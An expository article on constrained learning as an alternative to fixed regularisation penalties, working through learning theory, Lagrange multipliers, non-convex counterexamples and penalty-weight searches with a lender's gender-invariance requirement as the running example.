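# Constrained learning as an alternative to regularisation for imposing requirements on learned models

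## Learning from data and the ways to impose a requirement

Constrained learning means training a model on data so that it meets explicit limits on its behaviour, such as a ceiling on how often its decisions depend on a person's gender. The more common approach is regularisation, in which the designer adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises and hopes that making the total small will also make the model behave as required. Regularisation can also refer to penalties that only keep a model simple, but here it means a penalty used in place of a requirement.

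### Learning from a sample

Suppose a lender wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Each applicant has a record x (income, debts, employment) and an outcome y, repaid or not. A model f turns the record into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how bad the prediction is, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Applicants arrive according to some probability distribution D. The lender wants the model with the smallest expected loss, which is the average loss over everyone who might apply. Finding this model is called the population problem, and nobody can solve it directly because D is unknown.

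The lender has a sample of N past applicants. Empirical risk minimisation ("risk" means expected loss in statistics) replaces the expected loss with the average loss on the sample and picks the model that minimises that average. This minimisation is called the empirical problem.

The substitution can fail badly. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), gives the example of learning to predict whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. A predictor can memorise the sample, repeating the known answer for every papaya in it and answering "not tasty" for all others. Its error on the sample is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty, it is wrong about half of the new ones. The usual remedy is to choose only from a restricted set of candidate models fixed before seeing the data, called the hypothesis class H, such as all networks with a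 given architecture.

A restriction helps if it gives the class a property called uniform convergence. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, define it as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_n),y_n)\right|\le \zeta(N,\delta)\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } H,$$

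where the bound ζ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The words "for every f" matter most. For a single model that the lender fixed beforehand, the law of large numbers would be enough. But empirical risk minimisation chooses its model by looking at the sample, so it tends to pick models whose average on that particular sample is low by luck. If the sample average is within ζ of the truth for all the models at once, luck can account for only so much. The chosen model's expected loss is at most ζ above its sample average, its sample average is no higher than that of the best model in the class, and the best model's sample average is at most ζ above its own expected loss. So the chosen model comes within 2ζ of the best.

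Learning theorists call that conclusion probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984, and David Haussler extended it in 1992 to classes that contain no perfect model. A class is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, a learning rule can return a model within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, using a finite sample whose size does not depend on the distribution. For a class of a million candidates, one of which makes no mistakes, the textbook's bound of log(|H|/δ)/ε gives only about 1,700 examples for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence.

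This guarantee rules out a model that does well on the sample and much worse on new data, but if the class contains no good model, the result will still be poor. It is also unclear how much of this theory applies to the models people now use. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, report that despite much investigation, researchers still do not know whether uniform convergence explains the behaviour of practical neural networks, with meaningful results on both sides. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the classical bounds are often vacuous for large language models, because with so many parameters the bound on the error is too loose to exclude anything. The theory of constrained learning builds on the same tools, so its guarantees for very large networks are open to the same doubt.

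### Requirement and preference

Suppose the lender now adds a rule that changing an applicant's recorded gender, and nothing else in the record, may alter the decision for at most 1% of applicants.

A lender is choosing between two models. One predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants and changes its decision for 3% of them when their gender is switched. The other is correct for 88% and changes its decision for 0.8%. If insensitivity to gender is a preference, the lender may decide that two points of accuracy are worth the extra changed decisions. If it is a requirement that at most 1% of decisions change, the first model is ruled out, and would be even at 99% accuracy. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue in *Position* for constraints over penalties in deep learning, likewise say that a solution that violates a requirement is inadmissible, however well it does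 on the objective. A model that meets every requirement is called feasible, and the objective, here the prediction loss, only ranks the feasible models. The 1% limit is the constraint level.

These numbers are invented, but they are close to measured ones. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) trained a small neural network on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Reversing the recorded gender changed the prediction for around 8% of test cases. When they imposed a constraint during training, it changed the prediction for under 1%. Their task was predicting income, not credit, and they state that fairness involves more than this kind of invariance.

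Some models may pass such a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, varying only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction. If a model already meets a requirement, imposing it does not worsen the model's performance.

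The lender's rule, like expected loss, covers everyone who might apply, but the lender can only check it on a sample. Eight flips in a test of 1,000 applicants is an observed rate of 0.8%, but a model with a true rate of 1.3% would produce eight or fewer about one time in ten. The requirement therefore needs its own generalisation guarantee, because a guarantee about accuracy does not cover it.

### Three ways to impose the rule

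Building a rule into the model's structure gives the strongest guarantee, because no setting of the parameters can break it. For example, a network that divides money among assets must output shares that are non-negative and add up to one. A projection layer of the kind described in *Pinet* (2025) replaces the network's raw output with the nearest point that satisfies the rule. With two assets and a raw output of 0.9 and 0.5, the nearest permitted split is 0.7 and 0.3. The output complies for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, even if training went badly.

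This approach requires a way to compute the nearest permitted point. *Pinet* relies on convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) observe in *HardNet++* that many real problems are nonlinear and lack this structure. Their layer instead moves the output towards compliance in repeated steps, using a linear approximation of the rule at each one. Under certain regularity conditions, it can bring the output as close to compliance as the designer likes.

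These methods keep getting better, but they handle rules about a single output, while the lender's rule of "at most 1% of applicants" applies to the model's behaviour over the whole distribution of applicants. To project onto that rule, the lender would need to know which parameter settings have a flip rate below 1%. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can evaluate such a constraint exactly, because it depends on an unknown distribution. (The lender could compute and enforce a cap on the size of the parameters directly.) The paper adds that the scale and opacity of modern systems usually make it impractical to build properties into them.

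The lender could simply delete the gender field. A model that never sees recorded gender cannot respond to it, so the flip rate is exactly zero and the rule as worded is satisfied. Chamon and Ribeiro concede that in simple cases masking the field yields an invariant classifier, though it can create fairness problems of its own. But other fields may carry the same information. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which examines language models judging credit applicants from written profiles, marks certain input variables as carrying implicit gender or race information. Many statistical requirements, such as a ceiling on the error rate within each group of applicants, also cannot be imposed by deleting a field.

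Most practitioners add a penalty instead. They measure how far the predictions move when gender flips, multiply that by a weight fixed before training, and minimise the prediction loss plus the result. Ramirez and colleagues grant that the method applies to any differentiable problem, fits standard training software and needs little more computation per step than ordinary training. But the penalty only ensures that movement counts against a model to some extent. The formula doesn't include the 1% target, so a lender has to guess a weight, train, measure the flip rate and guess again.

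Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, note that choosing the weight can take both domain expertise and mastery of the optimisation algorithm, and that extra constraints make the choice harder. Another problem is that PAC guarantees apply to whatever the training minimises, which is now a sum. The lender can therefore learn that the sum will stay small on new applicants without learning that the flip rate will. For convex problems, some weight does reproduce the constrained solution, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

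The remaining option is to state the rule directly as a constraint and minimise the expected prediction loss over only those models whose flip rate is at most 1%. Any solution complies by definition, and the limit means the same thing for a small network as for a large one. Ramirez and colleagues strongly emphasise accountability. Raising the limit from 1% to 3% is a visible change to the specification, which an outsider can contest, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. If no model in the class has a flip rate of at most 1%, the constrained problem has no solution, but minimising a penalised objective would still yield a model, with no sign that the requirement had not been met.

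Constraints make learning harder. Ordinary training follows the gradient of a single objective, and nothing in that procedure keeps a model within a limit. With neural networks, even finding one feasible model can be hard. A model that meets the requirement on the sample must also meet it on the population, but classical learning theory covers only unconstrained problems. Ramirez and colleagues accept both difficulties and still think a non-negotiable requirement should start out as a constraint.

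### From Neyman and Pearson to Chamon's thesis

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied a problem of this kind for rules that reject a hypothesis H₀ from a sample. Such a rule can raise a false alarm, by rejecting H₀ when it is true, or miss, by accepting H₀ when an alternative H₁ is true. They wanted to limit false alarms to, say, "once in a hundred times" in the long run, and among rules with the same false-alarm rate they looked for the one that detects H₁ most often. If w is the set of samples on which the rule rejects H₀, the task is to maximise P₁(w), the probability under H₁ that a sample falls in w, subject to P₀(w) = ε, where P₀(w) is the same probability under H₀ and ε is the permitted false-alarm rate.

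They minimised P₀(w) − kP₁(w) without a constraint, leaving the constant k open. The best w consists of the samples that are at most k times as likely under H₀ as under H₁. They then set k to the value that makes the false-alarm rate equal ε. In their first worked example, the measurements are normally distributed with known standard deviation σ, and the mean under H₀ is a₀. If the alternatives all have higher means and ε is 5%, the best test rejects H₀ when the average of n measurements exceeds a₀ + 1.645σ/√n. The constant k balances the two kinds of error much as a penalty weight would, but the requirement determines its value, so it doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

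Neyman and Pearson could compute P₀ and P₁ because each hypothesis fully specified a distribution, but a learner has only samples. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) extends their idea to learning from samples, with spam filtering as one possible use. Ordinary classification minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, whereas this version minimises one and caps the other. The learner cannot compute the true error rates, so it can at best ensure that the cap holds with high probability.

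Luiz Chamon took up the general case in a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Constrained Learning And Inference* (De Oliveira Chamon, 2021). Engineers use expert knowledge to make learned systems behave as required, either by building the desired property into a model or by tuning the training objective towards it. Chamon accepts that this works, but argues that each fix tends to serve one behaviour, one context or even one instance of a problem, and typically does not transfer to other models and applications. For example, a weight that a lender found by trial and error for this year's network is a poor guide to next year's. As systems grow, tuning them by hand also becomes infeasible.

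Chamon instead treats requirements as constraints in a statistical optimisation problem and develops one theory for all such problems, including a definition of learning under constraints. Chamon concludes in the thesis that anyone who can handle ordinary learning tasks can also handle tasks with requirements. This strong claim depends on conditions on the losses, the class of models and the requirements.

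Constrained learning still requires expert judgement. Someone has to decide that the rule should concern recorded gender and that the level should be 1%. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two types of error to the investigator, and Chamon and Ribeiro warn that the choice of constraints can itself be an important source of bias.

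## When a penalty and a constraint give the same solution

Textbooks often treat a penalty and a constraint as two ways to write the same problem. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls the two approaches equivalent "in general" and proves it under stated assumptions. The proof is correct, so penalties can work. The case for constraints therefore depends on how many problems meet the assumptions and on how one would find the penalty weight that makes the two forms agree.

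### Two jobs for one technique

In the broad sense, regularisation is any extra term or limit in a fitting problem that gives the solution some property besides a good fit to the sample. People use it for two quite different purposes.

One use of a penalty is to keep a model simple enough to generalise. Linear regression with many variables can fit the noise in a sample by giving some variables large coefficients. Ridge regression discourages this by adding the sum of the squared coefficients, times a weight, to the prediction error. The lasso uses the sum of their absolute values instead, which tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero. *Introduction to Machine Learning* shows that, in a simplified case where the data follow a linear rule plus noise, the best ridge weight is not zero. The penalty biases the coefficients a little but makes them vary less from sample to sample.

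The same idea helps with compressing language models. Engineers who store a model's parameters in fewer bits usually pick the rounded values that best reproduce the original outputs on a small calibration sample. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on how far the rounded parameters drift from the originals. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, a moderate penalty weight gave the best average accuracy over eight tasks, even though increasing the weight worsens the fit to the calibration sample.

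In these cases, nobody needs the sum of squares or the drift to stay below a particular figure, so practitioners can try several weights and keep the one whose model predicts best on held-out data. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) reports that a weight tends to be easier to tune this way than a limit, because performance is usually robust to small changes in the weight but not in the limit. A penalty is therefore a sensible choice for controlling complexity, and Ramirez and colleagues accept it for regularisers of this kind.

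The other use of a penalty is to promote a required property. Lombardi, Baldo and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Regularized Approaches for Constrained Machine Learning*, note that researchers introduced such penalties to bring expert knowledge into a model, and that several now use them to enforce properties such as fairness.

The same penalty can control a model's complexity or impose a requirement on it. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds of repayment. Switching an applicant's recorded gender changes the log-odds by exactly the coefficient on gender, b, so the lender might add wb², a ridge penalty on that one coefficient, to the prediction loss. If the lender only wants better predictions, it should choose w by accuracy on held-out applicants. But if a regulator has capped b², the most accurate w may well leave b² above the cap. The dispute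 over penalties is about requirements like the regulator's, not about controlling complexity.

### Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov

Write θ for a model's parameters, L(θ) for its prediction loss and R(θ) for the requirement loss, which measures how far the model is from having the required property. The penalised problem, with a fixed weight w, is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)+w\,R(\theta),$$

and the constrained problem, with a level c, is

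$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\theta)\le c.$$

Mathematicians compared these forms in work on inverse problems long before anyone trained large neural networks. An inverse problem is to recover a cause from a noisy measurement of its effect, such as a sharp image from a blurred one. A tiny error in the measurement can change the exact solution enormously, so they looked for a solution that fits the measurement reasonably well and also agrees with prior knowledge, for example that the image is smooth. Lorenz and Worliczek (2012), in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*, set out three ways of doing this and trace all three to Russian work. In the table, "misfit" is the distance from the measured data, and R is small for solutions that agree with prior knowledge.

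| Form | Quantity to minimise | Limit | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | misfit + αR | none | the weight α |
| Ivanov | misfit | R ≤ τ | a bound on R for the true solution |
| Morozov | R | misfit ≤ δ | the noise level of the data |

Using a fixed penalty is Tikhonov's form, and constrained learning is Ivanov's form with prediction loss as the misfit. The lender could also use Morozov's form, by looking for the model least sensitive to gender among those that are wrong for at most 12% of applicants.

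Lorenz and Worliczek advise choosing between Ivanov's and Morozov's forms according to what one knows beforehand. Someone who knows an instrument's noise level can use it as δ in Morozov's form, and *Data-driven Morozov regularization of inverse problems* (2023) cites not having to select another parameter as an advantage. Similarly, a lender under a 1% rule can use Ivanov's form, because the rule sets c.

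Tikhonov's form became the usual one largely because it is easier to compute. Lorenz and Worliczek explain that it has an explicit solution in the classical linear setting with squared distances, while people usually handle the Ivanov and Morozov forms by solving a series of Tikhonov problems, adjusting α until the limit holds. (When R is a sum of absolute values, they find Ivanov's form the easiest of the three.) Vladimir Vapnik derived the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, from the principle of controlling the complexity of the candidate models, which is naturally an Ivanov problem. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita recount in *Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov regularization for support vector machine learning* that Vapnik nevertheless suggested Tikhonov's form, because it was easier to solve and gave the same solution under certain hypotheses.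 They prove the equivalence under milder conditions on the loss, and use it to solve the constrained forms with fast solvers that others had built for the penalised one.

### When the two forms agree

One half of the equivalence holds for any model. Lombardi and colleagues prove that whatever minimises the penalised objective also solves a constrained problem whose level is the requirement loss that the solution reaches. Suppose some other model had no more requirement loss and strictly less prediction loss. Its total would be lower, so the first model could not have been the minimiser. The proof works without convexity. But the level comes out of the training, so a lender who picks a weight gets the best model for some flip rate, perhaps 3%, and cannot set that rate in advance.

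The lender needs the converse, which is that for a given c some weight yields the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues state the standard conditions. L and R must be differentiable and convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The set of allowed parameters must also be convex, and the constrained solution θ* must lie in its interior. Finally, θ* must have a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 (equal to zero if R(θ*) is below c) with

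$$\nabla L(\theta^*)+\lambda\,\nabla R(\theta^*)=0.$$

When λ is positive, the direction that lowers the prediction loss fastest at θ* is also the direction that raises the requirement loss fastest, and λ is the ratio of the two slopes.

Now let λ be the weight. The gradient of L + λR at θ* is the left-hand side of the equation, so it is zero. The sum is convex because L and R are convex and λ is non-negative, and a convex function is at its global minimum wherever its gradient is zero. Therefore θ* minimises the penalised objective. Without convexity, a zero gradient does not guarantee a global minimum, and there may be no weight that recovers θ*.

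A multiplier must also exist, which requires a further assumption. Consider minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only permitted value is 0. The penalised objective x + wx² is lowest at −1/(2w), which approaches 0 as the weight w grows but never reaches it. The problem is that no point satisfies the constraint strictly, with x² < 0. The assumption that such a point exists is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, and *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation* (2021) uses it to obtain the multiplier in a convex problem. The lender's logistic regression satisfies this condition whenever the cap on b² is above zero, because b = 0 is then strictly inside the cap. The 1% rule is harder to handle because a flip rate is a count of changed decisions, which is not in general a convex function of the parameters, even for a linear model.

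θ* minimises the penalised objective, but other points may minimise it too. Suppose the objective is 3 − x, with x between 0 and 3, and the constraint is x ≤ 1. The constrained solution is x = 1, and its multiplier is 1. With a weight of 1, the penalised objective is (3 − x) + x, which equals 3 everywhere, so every x from 0 to 3 is a minimiser, including those that break the constraint. Any smaller weight gives x = 3, and any larger one gives x = 0. Lombardi and colleagues describe plateaus of this kind and note that some constrained solutions cannot be reached without a way of breaking ties.

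The problem does not arise if L is strictly convex, meaning that the line between any two points on its graph lies strictly above the graph in between. The penalised objective is then strictly convex too, so it cannot have two minimisers, because the point halfway between them would have a lower value. Ridge regression is strictly convex, but the lasso is only convex, so its solution need not be unique, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) points out.

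When solutions are unique, a lender can search for the right weight systematically. *Introduction to Machine Learning* shows that, under its assumptions, the requirement loss varies continuously with the weight and never rises as the weight increases. The loss falls from its unconstrained value towards the lowest possible value, so every level in between has a matching weight. The lender can raise the weight when the loss is too high and lower it when the loss is too low, until it is close to the required level. Chamon and colleagues, who favour constraints, agree that penalties giving feasible, optimal solutions are straightforward to find in convex problems.

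### A weight that stops working

The penalty weight that gives the same solution as a constraint is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, as *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines* (2013) observes for the lasso. It therefore depends on the data, the objective and the constraint level, and can change when any of them does.

In a toy version of the lender's problem, let x now be the flip rate in per cent, and suppose the lowest prediction loss available at that rate is (x − 3)². Without a constraint, training would give x = 3. Under the constraint x ≤ 1, the solution is x = 1. At that point the prediction loss has slope 2(1 − 3) = −4 and the requirement loss, which is x itself, has slope 1, so a penalty weight of 4 makes the slopes cancel. The penalised loss (x − 3)² + 4x has slope 2x − 2, which is zero at x = 1, so it gives the same solution as the constraint.

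Next year the applicants are different and the objective becomes (x − 5)². With the old weight, the lender minimises (x − 5)² + 4x, whose slope is 2x − 6, and gets x = 3. This flip rate is three times the limit, although the problem is still strictly convex and the weight was right a year earlier. The right weight is now 8. The limit is still 1, so a lender who solves the constrained problem gets x = 1 in both years.

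| Objective | Constrained solution | Matching weight | Solution with weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 3)² | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (x − 5)² | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2(x − 3)² | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| (x − 0.5)² | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The third row has the same applicants as the first. Only the scale of the loss has changed, as if a programmer had counted every error twice, but that is enough to break the rule. In the last row the most accurate model already complies, so the constraint has no effect, but the weight still pushes the flip rate to zero and needlessly makes the predictions worse. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018) makes a similar point about inverse problems. When the minimisers are unique, the three forms agree for certain parameter values, but the values people choose in practice may lead to different solutions.

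### Three things called a penalty

Ramirez and colleagues criticise only the fixed penalty, wR(θ) with w chosen before training, and only where the requirement is non-negotiable.

An excess penalty adds w·max(0, R(θ) − c), which is zero for any model that complies. In the toy problem, this penalty gives x = 1 for every weight of at least 4 in the first year and at least 8 in the second. The lender could therefore use a weight of 20 and get x = 1 in both years, though a weight of 4 would still give 3% in the second. Large weights do not always work this well, but Ramirez and colleagues regard classical penalties on violations as a principled way to solve the constrained problem and exempt them from their critique. An excess penalty is the same as a penalty on R when c is zero and R cannot be negative, because the excess is then R itself.

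The third method keeps the weighted sum but changes the weight during training. After each step, the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(R(\theta)-c)\}$$

raises the weight if the requirement loss is above its level and lowers it if there is slack, with a step size η. Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting η to zero gives back the fixed penalty. (The augmented Lagrangian method combines this kind of update with an extra penalty on violations.) Suppose the lender starts from a weight of 0 with η = 1 and solves the toy problem fully at each step. The flip rate goes 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and on towards 1, while the weight goes 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and on towards 4. If the objective then changes to (x − 5)², the flip rate jumps back to 3%, and the same rule moves the weight from 4 to 6, 7, 7.5 and on towards 8.

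## Why a fixed penalty does not guarantee that a requirement is met

The argument against fixed penalties in the papers by Chamon, Ramirez and their colleagues rests on four claims:

1. Generalisation theory bounds the error in the penalised sum, not the error in each of its terms.
2. Without convexity, there are constrained solutions that no weight can reach.
3. A weight does not state a level, so the designer has to search for a weight that happens to produce the right one.
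4. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement in a way that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

All four are correct as far as they go, but some of them go less far than they first seem to.

### A guarantee about the sum

Suppose the lender minimises L + 0.1R, where L is the prediction loss and R is the flip rate, and learning theory guarantees that the sum on the sample is within 0.02 of its true value. Even if the sample value of L is exact, the sample value of R can be off by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. A model that changes its decision for 1% of the applicants in the sample could therefore change it for 21% of all applicants without violating the guarantee. The error in R could be larger still if L were off in the opposite direction, because the two errors would partly cancel in the sum. Chamon and Ribeiro raise this objection to regularisation.

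But nobody has to settle for a guarantee about the sum, because uniform convergence can hold for each loss separately. Chamon and colleagues assume exactly this in their own theory of constrained learning, and they derive it from standard measures of how complex a class of models is. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of their bounds on the gap between sample and population is

$$\zeta(N,\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[1+\log\frac{4(2N)^{d}}{\delta}\right]},$$

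where N is the sample size, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of complexity. With d = 10 and a million applicants, every model in the class has a sample flip rate within about 1.2 percentage points of its true rate, with 95% confidence. That includes the model a penalty picks.

The lender can also measure the flip rate after training, when the model is fixed. If the true rate is 1%, a fresh sample of 10,000 applicants gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. This test works the same way however the lender trained the model.

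A fixed penalty does not guarantee that a model meets the requirement even on the sample. If a model meets the constraint on the sample, its sample flip rate is at most c, so its true rate is at most c + ζ. A penalised model's true rate is also at most ζ above its sample rate, but that sample rate could be anything because the training does not target c. Ramirez and colleagues correctly point out that requirements imposed through penalties need not generalise any better than constraints do, so generalisation gives little reason to prefer either method.

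### Solutions that no weight reaches

When the losses are convex, some penalty weight reproduces the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable example to show that this can fail without convexity, adapted from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova, *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021). The variable x lies between 0 and π/2, the prediction loss is cos x, the requirement loss is sin x, and the constraint level is 0.5.

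As x grows, the prediction loss falls and the requirement loss rises, so the best permitted x is the largest one, where sin x = 0.5. This is x = π/6, or about 0.52, and the prediction loss there is about 0.87.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + w sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − w sin x, is negative, so the function is concave and its minimum must be at one of the two ends of the interval. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where the requirement loss is 1, double the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the requirement loss is 0, well below the limit, but the prediction loss is the worst possible. At a weight of exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives the constrained solution, x = π/6.

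The constraint does have a multiplier. Setting the slope −sin x + λ cos x to zero at π/6 gives λ = tan(π/6), or about 0.577. But with that weight the penalised objective can be rewritten as

$$\cos x+0.577\,\sin x \approx 1.155\,\cos\!\left(x-\tfrac{\pi}{6}\right),$$

which is at its maximum when x = π/6. The weight that would have been right in a convex problem makes the desired solution the worst one available, and gradient descent from either side moves away from it.

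Each x can be plotted as a point, with its requirement loss on the horizontal axis and its prediction loss on the vertical axis. The points form a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which bulges away from the origin. All points with the same penalised total lie on a straight line of slope −w, and minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin for as long as it still touches the curve. Because the curve bulges outwards, the last contact is always at an end. More generally, minimising a weighted sum can only reach points on the lower-left edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing every attainable point. In this example, that edge is the straight line between the two ends, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). The constrained solution is well above it, at (0.5, 0.87).

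Limiting one loss avoids this problem because the solution is then the lowest point within a vertical strip of the picture, whatever the shape of the curve. Li and Kannan (2026), in *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems*, describe this method as more robust for non-convex trade-offs but more computationally demanding.

### Charging only for the excess

The failure depends on penalising sin x itself. Suppose the designer charges only for the part above the limit and minimises

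$$\cos x+w\,\max(0,\ \sin x-0.5).$$

Up to π/6 the penalty is zero and the prediction loss is falling, so the lowest value on that interval is 0.866, at π/6. Beyond π/6 the function is concave, so its lowest value is at one end of the interval, either 0.866 at π/6 or 0.5w at π/2. If w is above about 1.73, the overall minimum is at π/6.

| Weight | Solution when penalising sin x | Its requirement loss | Solution when penalising the excess | Its requirement loss |
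|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.577 | π/2 | 1 | π/2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | π/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | π/6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | π/6 | 0.5 |

In a convex problem, a weight slightly above the multiplier would be enough. Here the weight has to be three times the multiplier, but any larger value works too. The second claim is therefore an objection to weighted sums, not to penalties in general.

Many designers square the excess in such penalties to make the function smooth, but a small violation then remains at every finite weight. In the cosine example, a squared penalty with a weight of 10 gives a requirement loss of about 0.531, and a weight of 100 gives about 0.503. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the classical remedy of solving a sequence of problems with increasingly heavy penalties, so that the solutions approach the constrained one. Very large weights can make the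 optimisation numerically unstable, though they may not be necessary. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) argues that moderate weights work well when the true multipliers are small, as they tend to be for maximum likelihood and least squares in large samples. It adds that this argument may not apply to deep learning, where a model can have many more parameters than observations.

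Adjusting the weight during training doesn't solve the cosine problem by itself either, because the lowest point is still at an end whatever the multiplier is. Ramirez and colleagues report that with the plain update rule, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end. They got it to converge by adding a damping term, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated ones. With enough damping, the method found the constrained solution at every level they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. They note that this damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on squared violations. In this example, then, the constrained method and the successful penalty work for much the same reason.

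### How often the problem arises

Degrave and Korshunova turned a convex trade-off curve into a concave one by changing only the model, keeping the losses and the optimiser the same. Their example uses a cosine rather than a neural network, and it is hard to know how often real trade-off curves are concave. They add that most real curves probably mix the two shapes, so a slight change in the penalty weight can make the solution jump from one convex stretch to another. But they also say that nobody can plot the whole curve for a practical network, so a designer who can't find a good weight usually can't tell whether one exists.

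The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Cointegrated Regressors* (2026) studies regression with penalties that flatten out as a coefficient grows, unlike the lasso's penalty, which keeps rising at the same rate. When a limit on such a penalty is binding, a single penalty weight generally cannot reproduce the constrained solution.

Other work suggests that this failure may be less common than the theory allows. A problem can be non-convex in a network's parameters and still become convex after a one-to-one change of variables. *SURF* (2026) proves that if the losses are strongly convex after such a change, then each point on the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where neither loss can improve without the other getting worse, can be reached with some weight. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a search method that needs no convexity, for reducing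 bias in predictions from the Adult income dataset. The two methods produced similar trade-off curves, although the weighted sums needed more settings to cover them. Duality theory also gives a reason to expect smaller gaps in more expressive models.

The second claim is therefore true but hard to use. There is no general guarantee that some weighted sum will meet the requirement, but a particular lender with a particular network may still find a weight that does.

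### Searching for a weight

If a suitable weight does exist, the designer still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues searched for one for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, under a limit that at most 50% of its connections may be in use. They started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the share of connections in use was within one percentage point of 50%. The search took seven complete training runs.

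| Run | Penalty weight | Connections in use | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The experiment repeats one from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), which some of the same researchers wrote. That paper reports that constrained training reliably reached the desired sparsity across many architectures and datasets, with competitive accuracy.

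The seven runs are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because run 2 already met the limit with a training accuracy as good as that of run 1. Ramirez and colleagues say that run 2's extra sparsity reduced performance, but their training accuracies do not show this. Someone who only needed to be under 50% could have stopped after run 2. The last five runs were needed only to get close to the limit, which matters on harder tasks where each lost connection reduces accuracy.

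In their other experiment, meeting the requirement does reduce accuracy. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points from two classes and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%, though only half of the points belong to that class. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating a multiplier.

None of the 20 penalty weights brought the average probability within a percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%. A weight of 2.15 raised it to 75% and larger weights higher still, until at a weight of 100 the model assigned almost everything to class 0. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in the time available. The constrained model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised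 model closest to the target.

Some fixed weight may still work here. In nearly all of the successful runs, the multiplier settled at 1.83, which is between two weights on the grid, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues say that a finer search may well find a suitable weight in that gap, and a few more runs of bisection might have been enough. But the experiment does show that the designer has to choose a weight more precisely than a step size. The working step sizes ranged from about 0.002 to 100, whereas the working weights, if there are any, all lie in an interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end.

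A step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it affects only how training reaches the target, whereas the weight determines the target itself, in units that have no obvious meaning. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to the penalty weight when training a network to classify digits and reconstruct each image to within a set error. With a fixed penalty, changing the weight by a factor of ten strongly altered the resulting model. The fixed penalty also needed more careful tuning than a method that solves a sequence of penalised problems.

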